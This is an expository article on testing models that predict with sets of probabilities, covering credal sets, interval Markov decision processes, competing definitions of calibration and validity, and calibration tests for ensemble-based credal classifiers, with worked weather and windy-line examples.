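# Testing Models That Predict with Sets of Probabilities

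## What a model that outputs sets of probabilities says

A probabilistic forecast assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that allows a forecast to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One of the simplest examples is "The chance of rain tomorrow is 20 to 30 percent." The idea is older than machine learning. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that have a probability from uncertainty to which nobody can assign one (now called Knightian uncertainty), and the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book remains a standard reference for the theory. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, list much recent machine-learning work that builds on the theory, from classification to causal inference.

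Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, gives the usual reasons for predicting with sets of probabilities: scarce data, vague expert judgement and unknown dependencies. A more important reason here is that a model learned from finite data almost certainly gets the exact numbers wrong. Testing a single learned model is therefore uninformative because it is already expected to fail, as Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. A set of distributions may contain the right one, so it makes sense to test whether it does.

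### Credal sets, with one example worked through

A credal set is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a smallest expected value over the set always exists. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. The set of coins whose chance of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 is not convex, because an even mixture of a 1/4 coin and a 3/4 coin lands on heads half the time. For a single forecast, requiring convexity loses little, because adding the missing mixtures never changes the smallest or largest expected value.

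The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The lower probabilities of all events determine the upper ones, and vice versa, because the upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. In this field, a gamble is any payoff that depends on the outcome, and its lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected values over the set.

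Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow a 0.50 to 0.70 chance of being dry, a 0.20 to 0.40 chance of light rain and a 0.05 to 0.20 chance of heavy rain. The credal set contains every triple of probabilities that falls within these bounds and sums to 1. These triples form a hexagon, whose six corners are listed below. The last column concerns an umbrella seller who takes in 0 on a dry day, 10 in light rain and 40 in heavy rain.

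| Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 6 |

An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum and maximum occur at corners of the set. Here the lower expectation of the takings is 4.5 and the upper expectation is 11. Listing the corners is laborious when there are many outcomes, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut. Every outcome starts at its lower bound, which in this example uses 0.75 of the probability and leaves 0.25. The remainder goes to the outcome with the worst payoff until that outcome reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, until none is left. Dry weather gets 0.20 and light rain gets the last 0.05, which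 produces the first row of the table. Going through the outcomes in the opposite order produces the fourth row.

The bounds on a combined outcome are not simply the sums of the bounds on single outcomes. Rain of either kind has an upper probability of 0.50 and a lower probability of 0.30, because dry weather can have at most 0.70. Adding the separate bounds for light and heavy rain would give 0.25 and 0.60. That range is too wide because no distribution in the set puts both kinds of rain at their lower bounds at once, or both at their upper bounds. The same mistake applied to the takings gives a range of 4 to 12.

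Not every credal set comes from a list of intervals. The forecaster might add that light rain is at least twice as likely as heavy rain, which cuts off part of the hexagon along a slanted line that no bounds on single outcomes can reproduce. Škulj notes that the lower expectations of all gambles together do determine the set. This is one reason the theory uses gambles and expectations rather than only probabilities of events.

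### An interval for a probability and an interval for a quantity

"The chance of rain is 20 to 30 percent" looks a lot like "tomorrow's temperature will be 12 to 16 degrees", and the literature makes things worse by calling both of them interval forecasts. They are different objects. The second is a prediction interval: a range for the quantity itself, issued with a stated probability of containing it. Its basic test is coverage. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write this as P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 1 − α, where Y is the outcome, L and U are the ends of the interval and α is the permitted rate of misses. For a central 90 percent interval, about 5 percent of temperatures should fall below the interval and 5 percent above it. One reads the thermometer each day and counts. (Even then the count can mislead, since intervals that are too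 wide in summer and too narrow in winter may have the right coverage over the year. Allen and colleagues are mainly concerned with catching failures of that sort.)

Nothing similar works for the chance of rain, because tomorrow it either rains or it doesn't, and neither outcome lies in the interval from 0.20 to 0.30. The widths also mean different things. A precise forecast, such as a bell curve centred on 14 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1.2, already yields the 90 percent interval from 12 to 16, and the width reflects how much temperatures vary. The width of a probability interval reflects how far the forecaster has left the distribution open. A coin known to be fair has a probability interval of zero width, even though it is as unpredictable as a coin can be. A forecaster can combine the two by using a credal set of temperature distributions, under which the range from 12 to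 16 degrees might have a lower probability of 0.85.

### Prices, or a claim about the world

People mean at least two things by a credal set, and the difference decides what data can do to it.

Walley interprets the numbers as prices. If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, a forecaster who gives the interval from 0.20 to 0.30 will buy it at any price up to 0.20 and sell it at any price from 0.30 upwards. Between those prices, the forecaster does neither. Miranda (2012) defends this indecision in lecture slides on the theory, arguing that with little information, a range may be preferable to one precise and possibly wrong price. The same interpretation applies to every gamble. In the example above, the forecaster would pay up to 4.5 for the right to the umbrella seller's takings and would sell that right for 11 or more.

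*Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2021) makes the commitment explicit with a game between three players. Forecaster announces the interval and so agrees to certain trades, Sceptic picks any combination of those trades, and Reality determines the outcome. If Sceptic buys the rain ticket at 0.30, Sceptic gains 0.70 if it rains and loses 0.30 if it doesn't. The average gain is 0 when the probability of rain is 0.30 and negative when it is lower. More generally, the trades open to Sceptic are exactly the gambles whose upper expectation is at most 0.

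The other reading is a claim: some distribution governs the outcome, and that distribution lies in the set. It need not be anyone's opinion. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a more psychological picture, in which the set is a "credal committee" whose members each hold one opinion and together represent the beliefs of one person.)

A forecast is testable in the ordinary sense when it claims that the true probability lies within a given range, because that claim has consequences that can turn out false. If the true chance of rain on each of 1,000 days lies between 0.20 and 0.30, then rain on 600 of them is all but impossible, though a single rainy day shows almost nothing. A list of prices describes only the trades the forecaster is prepared to make. A wet month may bankrupt the forecaster without showing that they were unwilling to trade at those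 prices.

The prices can still be used to test the claim that the true distribution lies in the set. If it does, no trade open to Sceptic has a positive expected gain, so a Sceptic who keeps getting richer is evidence that it lies elsewhere. Tests by betting rely on this. De Cooman and De Bock do without a true distribution. On their account, a sequence of outcomes is random for an interval forecast when no allowable betting strategy can make Sceptic infinitely rich on it without borrowing. This may appeal to readers who doubt that tomorrow has a true chance of rain, and the trades are the same under either view. For the engineering uses discussed here, though, the natural reading of the set is as a claim about the true distribution, since a safety argument depends on something being true of the environment.

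### From one forecast to a world model

A robot needs a forecast for every situation it may get into, and its own actions partly determine which situations those are. A credal world model assigns a credal set for the next observation to every history, meaning every finite sequence of past observations and actions. Kurečka and colleagues call this a robust model, and de Cooman and De Bock call the version with two outcomes and no actions a "forecasting system".

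Such a model is valid if, after every history that can occur, the true next-step distribution lies in the model's set. In symbols, with q for the true distribution and δ for the model, q(· | h) belongs to δ(h) for every history h of positive probability. (Kurečka and colleagues say "consistent with the model".) The environment need not be memoryless or behave the same way over time. But the model is invalid if its set excludes the true distribution after even one reachable history. Which histories are reachable depends on how the agent acts, so a model can be valid for a cautious agent and invalid for an adventurous one in the same environment.

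Most concrete models have more structure. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a transition probability for each possible next state. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a robust MDP as a set of MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities. In the best-known case, the interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the probabilities for each state and action must still sum to 1.

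The running example is a small interval MDP from Kurečka and colleagues. An agent stands on a line of cells and can try to move left or right. The modeller starts from an estimate that a move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the agent to the neighbouring cell on the opposite side. As a precaution, the modeller widens this to the interval from 0.65 to 0.85, for both directions and in every cell. But the modeller has overlooked a wind that shifts 0.20 of probability towards the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. Both numbers lie outside the interval, so the model is invalid. The error is easy to miss because an agent that moves left and right equally often succeeds 75 percent of the time overall, which is the middle of the interval.

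The interval MDP treats each direction and each cell separately, and this property has a name. A model is rectangular if the distribution after each history may be chosen from its set independently of the choices after other histories. The term comes from the fact that independent ranges for two numbers form a rectangle. Suppose the modeller had thought of wind, and had described it with a single unknown w between −0.10 and 0.10, so that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.75 + w and moves to the left with probability 0.75 − w. Each direction, taken alone, still ranges from 0.65 to 0.85. But now 0.85 to the right forces 0.65 to the left, and the possible pairs form a diagonal line across the square. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, offers a quick visual check for this: see whether one parameter turns up in the transitions out of two different states.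 (There is a halfway house, called s-rectangular, that permits such links between actions in the same state and forbids them between states. The stricter kind, which the interval MDP satisfies, is called (s,a)-rectangular.)

The main reason for assuming rectangularity is computational. Dynamic programming, the standard way of solving an MDP, calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, this works only for the two rectangular kinds of uncertainty set. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

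The drawback is that a rectangular model includes combinations of probabilities that no shared cause could produce. This makes worst-case values more pessimistic. It also makes the model harder to refute, which planning researchers have less reason to discuss. For example, if both directions succeeded with probability 0.85, that would contradict the one-wind model but not the interval model.

### Fixed once, or free to change

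"The coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias in that range, or that each toss has its own bias, which can be anywhere in the range. Škulj distinguishes three versions in the literature, each strictly more permissive than the one before. Two tosses are enough to tell them apart. The table shows the possible values for the probability that the two tosses differ.

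| What the interval allows | Probability that two tosses differ |
|---|---|
| One bias, fixed for good | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A new bias at each toss, set without regard to earlier results | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| A new bias at each toss, which may depend on earlier results | 0.40 to 0.60 |

If both tosses have the same bias p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed one half. If the bias is 0.6 on the first toss and 0.4 on the second, the probability rises to 0.52. If the second bias can depend on the first result, tails can have probability 0.6 after heads, and heads can have probability 0.6 after tails. The tosses then differ with probability 0.6, whatever the first bias was.

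Validity, as defined above, corresponds to the last row. A coin whose bias alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore not a counterexample to a credal world model with the constant interval from 0.4 to 0.6, though a long enough record of tosses would refute every fixed bias. De Cooman and De Bock see this as trading precision for simplicity, since a constant interval can replace a complicated sequence of precise forecasts. In the long run, the share of heads converges to the bias if the bias is fixed, but may fluctuate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever if the bias varies within that range.

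The distinction can matter a great deal to an agent that can learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, only one of two buttons leads to a reward, and nobody knows which. If the answer is fixed, the agent learns it from the first press and presses the right button from then on. If the answer may change each time, the agent learns nothing from the first press and can do no better than choose at random every time. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the guaranteed return is about 4.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

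For interval MDPs, the worst case depends less on whether each probability is fixed or can vary within its range from step to step. Suilen and colleagues report a result, due to Iyengar, that the optimal worst-case value of an (s,a)-rectangular model is the same under both assumptions, provided that the agent's choices depend only on the current state. People who compute guarantees can therefore often ignore the distinction, but it matters for testing the model, because data that rule out a single fixed probability in the range may still be compatible with one that varies within it.

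On the windy line, the model implies that five attempted moves to the left in a row, with room to make them, all succeed with probability at least 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.116. But in the actual wind, the probability is 0.050.

A proof of safety relative to a credal world model covers only environments that stay inside the model's sets. In an exercise, Grand-Clément asks readers to show that a policy computed from a set estimated from data achieves at least its worst-case return with at least the probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities. A safety proof assumes that the model's sets contain the true probabilities, so the evidence for this has to come from testing the model against data. Guaranteed-safe AI, the programme of deploying AI systems only with such proofs, therefore depends on these tests.

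## What it means for a set of probabilities to be calibrated

A forecaster who announces precise probabilities is calibrated if it rains on about 10 percent of the days they gave a 10 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they announce. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) argue that calibration matters in practice because anyone who takes the bets that look favourable by a calibrated forecaster's probabilities cannot lose money in the long run.

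The literature has no agreed definition of calibration for intervals and sets, and the several definitions it does have disagree about fairly simple cases. Suppose a forecaster announces an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for rain every day, while the true chance is 0.2 on odd-numbered days and 0.8 on even-numbered days. Most of the definitions accept this forecast, even though the true chance is never inside the interval.

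### Counting events

The simplest definition comes from an appendix to Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the lower and upper probability on day i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecasts are calibrated if

Σ lᵢ ≤ Σ yᵢ ≤ Σ uᵢ,

that is, if the number of rainy days lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gives 0.2 to 0.3 on each of 200 days passes if it rains on 40 to 60 of them. An insurer who pays 1,000 for every rained-off match can then expect to pay between 40,000 and 60,000 over those 200 days. It makes no difference which matches the rain spoils, because each costs the same. (If some matches cost more than others, the insurer needs a separate count for each price.) Höltgen thinks that predicting counts like this is what probabilities are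 for.

The formula deliberately contains only forecasts and outcomes. Höltgen argues that there are no true probabilities to discover, because every probability depends on how somebody chose to describe the situation. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably a figure for women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted patients into other categories could have given a different number.

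Without true probabilities, whether a forecast passes depends partly on luck. On a single day the number of rainy days is 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.4 to 0.6 fails whatever happens. A precise forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin passes on 100 tosses only if exactly 50 land heads, which happens about 8 percent of the time. Höltgen suggests turning a precise forecast into an interval by adding a small margin on both sides, which can shrink as the number of events grows. But an interval forecast can need a margin too. If the true chance of rain is 0.6 every day and the forecast is 0.4 to 0.6, the number of rainy days exceeds the upper bound about half the time, however long the record. To keep luck out of the comparison, "frequency" below means the long-run frequency unless a number of days is given.

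The more serious weakness is that errors can cancel. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.8 to 0.9 on 50 days that all stay dry, and at 0.1 to 0.2 on 50 days that all turn out wet. The lower bounds add up to 45 and the upper bounds to 55. The forecaster passes because it rains on 50 days, which is between those totals.

### Choosing the groups

The obvious repair is to count within groups of days. Following the practice for precise forecasts, one can group the days by the interval announced and require, for every interval from l to u, that

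l ≤ (rainy days with this interval) / (all days with this interval) ≤ u.

This catches the backwards forecaster, since it never rains on the days given the interval from 0.8 to 0.9. It doesn't catch the forecaster who says 0.4 to 0.6 every day, because all the days fall into one group. Over 1,000 days, it should rain on about 100 of the 500 odd days and about 400 of the 500 even days. The total of about 500 is within the 400 to 600 that the forecasts imply. But the forecasts also imply 200 to 300 rainy days among the odd days, and the same among the even days. Chance cannot explain the gap, as the standard deviation for each set of 500 days is only about 9 days.

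The windy line from the previous section has the same problem, because grouping by interval combines leftward and rightward moves.

Grouping by interval can also penalize a forecaster for noticing a real pattern. Suppose a second forecaster notices that odd days are drier, and announces 0.4 to 0.5 on odd days and 0.5 to 0.6 on even days. This forecaster fails because the announcements now separate odd days from even ones, and neither interval contains the true chance. Even making a forecast more cautious can turn a pass into a failure. The first forecaster would fail after widening the interval to 0.4 to 0.61 on odd days only. Forecasters can therefore protect themselves by not distinguishing between days, which is a good reason to let somebody else choose the groups.

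De Cooman and De Bock allow a very large family of groups, each chosen by a selection rule. A selection rule is a computer program that decides before each day whether to include it, using only the outcomes so far. They prove that if a sequence is random for a constant interval (in their betting sense), then the frequency of rain along every infinite subsequence selected by such a rule must eventually stay within the interval, up to an arbitrarily small error. For varying intervals that a program can compute, they prove a version of Höltgen's condition. Along every selected subsequence, the average of yᵢ − lᵢ cannot remain below zero in the long run, and the average of yᵢ − uᵢ cannot remain above zero.

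The forecast of 0.4 to 0.6 fails because "include the odd days" is one of the allowed rules. De Cooman and De Bock show that when the chance alternates between two values, a constant interval passes exactly when it contains both, so here it must include everything from 0.2 to 0.8. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, one rule picks out only the wet days and another only the dry ones, so the only constant interval that passes is 0 to 1.

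Some errors still escape all of these rules. In another of de Cooman and De Bock's examples, the chance is alternately above and below one half, and after n days it differs from one half by √(8/(n + 33)). It is 0.99 on the first day and 0.01 on the second, and on the ten-thousandth it is still off by almost 0.03. A forecaster who always says exactly 0.5 is wrong every day, but the error fades, so the frequency converges to one half along every selected subsequence. De Cooman and De Bock prove that a bettor who knows the pattern can still become arbitrarily rich against this forecaster, so the forecast can be refuted, but not by limiting frequencies alone.

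### A calibrated forecast somewhere in the set

Machine-learning researchers often get their credal sets from an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. The credal set for an input x then consists of all mixtures of the models' predictions for x. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, call such a set calibrated if at least one mixture is calibrated in the ordinary sense. With models f₁ to f_M and non-negative weights λ₁ to λ_M that sum to 1, the mixture is

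f_λ(x) = λ₁f₁(x) + … + λ_M f_M(x),

and calibration, in the strongest form that they consider, requires

P(Y = k | f_λ(X) = s) = s_k

for every outcome k and every distribution s that the mixture produces. In words, among the inputs that receive the distribution s, the outcomes really have the distribution s. (Weaker forms check only the most probable class, or one class at a time.)

This definition uses the same weights for every input, so it rejects some sets that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Model A predicts 0.3 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, while model B predicts 0.5 and 0.8. The interval between the two predictions contains the true chance on both kinds of day. But every fixed mixture of the models gives even days a probability 0.3 higher than odd days, while the true chances differ by 0.5. Because the mixture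 gives the two kinds of day different probabilities, it is calibrated only if both equal the true chances, which no fixed mixture can achieve.

*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) removes this problem by letting the weights depend on the input. In the example, all the weight goes to A on odd days and to B on even days, so the set counts as calibrated. Both papers build statistical tests on their definitions.

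The extra freedom makes the condition easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. The forecaster who always says 0.4 to 0.6 passes because 0.5 lies in the interval every day and it rains on half the days. The second forecaster, who says 0.4 to 0.5 on odd days and 0.5 to 0.6 on even days, passes for the same reason. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency is always calibrated, so a forecaster passes whenever all of their sets contain that frequency, regardless of what happens on particular kinds of day. Jürgens and colleagues note that a set can contain many calibrated combinations, most of which need not resemble the true distribution.

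### Validity, and how the definitions are ordered

None of the definitions so far requires the true distribution to be in the set case by case. That is validity, which Jürgens and colleagues define for classifiers in the same way as for a credal world model, with the input x in place of the history:

P(Y | X = x) ∈ S(x) for every x,

where S(x) is the credal set announced for x. The forecast of 0.4 to 0.6 is not valid, and this definition finally rejects it.

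The definition rejects this forecast if x includes the date. If the forecaster's inputs contain neither the date nor any other clue to it, the chance of rain given those inputs is 0.5, and the forecast is valid. A complete enough description of the atmosphere might leave only chances of 0 and 1, and then an interval from 0.2 to 0.3 could never be valid. Höltgen's objection to true probabilities is strongest here, because nothing in the weather makes one description the right one. The difficulty is smaller for a credal world model because the definition specifies the description as the history of observations and actions. The length of the history reveals whether the day is odd or even, so a world model that always gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is invalid.

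Validity can also seem too strict. A set that misses the true probability by 0.001 in one rare situation is invalid, even if nobody would notice the difference.

The main drawback of validity is that one usually can't check it directly. Jürgens and colleagues point out that a typical dataset contains only one outcome for each input, from which one can learn almost nothing about a distribution. They therefore test calibration instead, because a valid set is always calibrated in their sense. To see why, let p(x) be the true distribution given x. Validity means that S(x) contains p(x), so for each x some choice of weights λ(x) makes f_λ(x) equal to p(x). Take all the inputs for which p(x) is some particular distribution s. Outcome k has probability s_k for each of these inputs, so it also has probability s_k among all of them together, as calibration requires.

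The proof needs weights that vary with x, so a valid set can fail the fixed-weight definition of Mortier and colleagues. A calibrated set need not be valid. In the example of the alternating days, the constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, although the true chance is never in the set. A calibration test can therefore show that a set is invalid, but not that it is valid.

The remaining implications take a line or two each.

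- Validity implies calibration within groups that received the same set. The distribution of outcomes in such a group is an average of distributions that all lie in one closed, convex set, so it lies in the set as well.
- Calibration within those groups implies that a calibrated combination exists, if the weights may vary. For every case in a group, choose the group's own distribution of outcomes.
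- The existence of a calibrated combination implies that the overall frequency lies between the average lower and average upper probability. The combination stays within the bounds every day, and its average equals the overall frequency.

Each definition is strictly weaker than the one before. The table shows which definitions are met by the forecasts discussed so far and by two wider ones. In the backwards forecaster's row, rain is certain on as many days as it is impossible. In all the other rows, the true chance of rain alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, and the inputs include the date.

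| Forecast | Overall count | Some calibrated combination | Groups with the same interval | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.4–0.5 on odd days, 0.5–0.6 on even days | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.4–0.6 every day | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.2–0.8 every day | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0–1 every day | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Calibration along all selected subsequences would come between the last two columns. It is stricter than grouping by interval if a program can determine which interval the forecaster will announce next. It is still weaker than validity, as the fading error above shows.

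### The forecast that cannot fail

The vacuous forecast, in the last row of the table, would pass whatever the outcomes were. The number of rainy days is always between zero and the total number of days, and the frequency of rain in any group of days is between 0 and 1. The set of all distributions contains the true one, so the forecast is valid and, by the proof above, contains a calibrated combination. Höltgen acknowledges that the vacuous forecast always meets the counting criterion, and de Cooman and De Bock prove that every sequence of outcomes is random for the interval from 0 to 1.

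Any set that contains a valid set is also valid, so a forecaster can always make validity easier to achieve by widening the sets. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) defines calibration relative to the losses in a decision problem and finds the same for the one-sided version of its condition. In the example of alternating days, a forecaster who says 0.2 to 0.8 every day and one who says exactly 0.2 on odd days and exactly 0.8 on even days are both valid, but only the second helps someone decide when to hold a picnic.

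So neither calibration nor validity is a sufficient standard for an imprecise forecast. Mortier and colleagues therefore want a credal set to contain the true distribution and to be as small as possible.

### Calibrated rules for updating a set

Grünwald and Halpern also end up asking for small sets, though they start from a different question. Their agent begins with a set 𝒫 of joint distributions for an observation X and an outcome Y. After seeing X = x, the agent uses some rule Π to produce a new set, Π(𝒫, x). The standard rule is conditioning, which replaces each distribution in 𝒫 by its conditional distribution given x. Grünwald and Halpern call a rule calibrated relative to 𝒫 if, for every observation x that 𝒫 allows,

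(𝒫 | [x])_Y = Π(𝒫, x)_Y.

Here [x] stands for all the observations that lead the agent to announce the same set for Y as x does, and the subscript means that only the distributions of Y matter. To test a rule, one takes all the observations that lead to the same announcement, conditions the original set on the event that one of them occurs, and checks that the result equals the announcement. Under this definition, unlike the earlier ones, an announcement can therefore fail by being too wide as well as too narrow.

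Conditioning itself can fail to be calibrated. In one of their examples, put here in terms of a coin and a lamp, the agent knows that the coin is fair and sees a lamp that is either red or green, without knowing how its colour is related to the toss. Red might mean heads, tails or nothing at all, so the chance of heads given red could be anything from 0 to 1, and the same holds given green. An agent who conditions therefore goes from a chance of exactly 0.5 to the vacuous interval whichever colour appears, which is known as dilation. The agent announces the same interval for both colours, and over both colours together the chance of heads is exactly 0.5. The vacuous interval isn't equal to that, so conditioning is not calibrated here, but ignoring the lamp is.

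Requiring equality still allows some uninformative forecasts. Suppose instead that the lamp is red exactly when the coin lands heads, and that the coin's bias is completely unknown. An agent who ignores the lamp always announces the interval from 0 to 1. This rule is calibrated because the chance of heads over both colours together can be anything from 0 to 1. But an agent who looks at the lamp knows the result for certain, and that rule is calibrated too. Grünwald and Halpern therefore add a stronger requirement, sharp calibration, under which no other calibrated rule may announce a subset of the agent's set after every observation and a strictly smaller set after at least one. The rule that ignores the lamp fails this requirement because the rule that uses the lamp always announces a smaller set.

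If the set 𝒫 is convex, some sharply calibrated rule exists, and every such rule sorts the possible observations into groups and conditions only on which group the actual observation belongs to. Ignoring the observation means putting all observations in one group, and ordinary conditioning means giving each its own group. If 𝒫 is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is sharply calibrated. The set for the fair coin and the uninterpreted lamp isn't rectangular, because if heads is more likely than not after red, it must be less likely than not after green.

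Convexity matters more here than it did for a single forecast. In another of their examples, 𝒫 contains just four distributions. After either of two equally likely observations, the chance of a particular outcome is 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the distribution, so the announced set is {1/4, 1/2} in both cases. But one distribution in 𝒫 gives the outcome a chance of 1/2 after one observation and 1/4 after the other. The average is 3/8, which is not in the announced set.

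All of this calibration is relative to the agent's own set and involves no data. If the history is the observation and the agent's way of choosing actions is fixed, a rectangular credal world model with closed, convex sets is sharply calibrated relative to the set of processes it allows. It only has to give its own set for the next observation after each history. This is true even of the windy-line model, whose intervals exclude the true probability in both directions.

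## Testing credal classifiers on held-out data

A classifier gives each input, such as a photograph, a probability for every possible label. A credal classifier gives it a credal set, which is a set of such probability distributions. Researchers normally evaluate classifiers on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training. But each photograph usually has only one label, which is too little to check directly whether its credal set is valid, meaning that it contains the true distribution. Researchers can instead test calibration, which needs only one label per input because it pools many inputs, or they can collect dozens of labels for the same input and treat their frequencies as the true distribution.

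### Searching for a calibrated mixture

In 2023 Mortier and colleagues published the first calibration test for credal classifiers built from an ensemble. Its null hypothesis is that some mixture of the models is calibrated, with the same weights for every input. The test needs a number that measures how badly calibrated a mixture is, and a common choice is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the inputs into bins by the probability of their most probable label and compares this probability with the accuracy in each bin:

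ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · |accuracy in bin j − average top probability in bin j|,

where nⱼ of the N inputs fall into bin j. This version checks only the top label. A stricter, classwise version makes a similar comparison for every label and averages the results.

Even a perfectly calibrated mixture has some error on a finite sample, so the test first estimates how much error chance alone produces.

1. Draw N inputs at random from the held-out data, with replacement, and ignore their real labels.
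2. Pick the weights of a mixture at random.
3. Draw an artificial label for each input from the mixture's own prediction. The mixture is now calibrated by construction, so its error on these labels is due to chance.
4. Repeat this many times (100 in the experiments on synthetic data). For a test at the 5 percent level, the threshold is the error that only 5 percent of the repetitions exceed.
5. Return to the real labels and search for the weights with the smallest error.
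6. Reject the null hypothesis if even this error is above the threshold.

In the weather example from the previous section, model A gives rain a chance of 0.3 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, model B gives 0.5 and 0.8, and the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose there are 1,000 days of data, and the error is the gap between forecast and frequency, averaged over the two kinds of day. With artificial outcomes, the error is usually about 0.02, and the threshold is about 0.03. With the real outcomes, a mixture that gives model A the weight w is too high by 0.2(1 − w) on odd days and too low by 0.2w on even days, so the error is about 0.1 whatever the weights are. This is above the threshold, so the test rejects the set even though it is valid.

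The test also has a bias in the opposite direction. It compares the smallest error that any mixture achieves on the real labels with the error, on the artificial labels, of the mixture that generated them. If some mixture is calibrated, the search will usually find another that fits the noise in the sample better. The test then rejects less often than its nominal 5 percent, and it is also less likely to detect real miscalibration.

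Mortier and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on 1,000 synthetic datasets of 100 inputs each, with ten models and ten labels. With either version of the expected calibration error, false rejections mostly stayed below the nominal rate, and the test had reasonable power to detect miscalibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, an older measure from medical statistics, had little power when the true distribution lay between the set and the nearest corner of the space of distributions. A kernel-based error, which compares pairs of inputs instead of using bins, produced too many false rejections.

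They then tested four kinds of classifier on four image collections, a set of bacterial gene sequences and a set of proteins. A deep ensemble consisted of ten networks trained from different random starting points. A dropout network made ten predictions for each input, each with a random part of its last layer switched off. They used two network architectures for each image collection, so each kind of classifier had ten trials.

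| Classifier | Rejected on the top label | Rejected on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dropout network, rate 0.1 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropout network, rate 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Deep ensembles do well here as long as only the top label counts. But a model can pass the test and still classify poorly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a single network failed even though it classified 78 percent of the test images correctly, while the same architecture with a dropout rate of 0.6 passed with 30 percent correct. Mortier and colleagues suggest that a higher dropout rate makes the models more diverse and the set larger, so the set is more likely to contain the true distribution.

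A pass may also depend on a mixture that nobody would use. People normally take the plain average of a deep ensemble's predictions. For one of the CIFAR-10 ensembles, this average had an accuracy of 83 percent and a calibration error of 0.168. The search found weights that reduced the error to 0.015 but also reduced the accuracy to 76 percent. Those weights let the ensemble pass the top-label test even though its plain average was badly calibrated.

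There may sometimes be too little held-out data. The bacteria dataset was the only one on which a single network passed, and its held-out part contained 1,136 examples for 2,659 possible labels, so more than half of the labels could not appear in it.

### Weights that depend on the input

Jürgens and colleagues changed the test so that it would no longer reject valid sets like the one in the weather example. They let a neural network choose the weights separately for each input x. The network learns a weight function λ(x) by minimizing

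L(f_λ) + γ · g(f_λ),

where f_λ is the combined prediction, g is its calibration error and γ sets how much that error counts. L is a scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest for the true distribution. It is needed because calibration error alone is a poor guide: a prediction that always repeats the overall frequencies has none.

The network learns from one part of the held-out data and the test uses another, so the weights cannot fit chance patterns in the test sample. The artificial labels now come from the learned combination instead of random mixtures. Jürgens and colleagues point out that random weights sample the set unevenly, with too many mixtures near the middle. With ten models, only about 2 percent of random weightings give any one model more than half of the weight.

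These changes have a cost. The learned weights may not be the best ones for new inputs, and then a calibrated set can fail. In theory, a set without a calibrated combination is certainly invalid. In practice, a rejection shows that one particular combination is miscalibrated, and the step from there to "no combination is calibrated" relies on the network having learned well. (The older test has a similar weakness, since its search can miss the best weights.)

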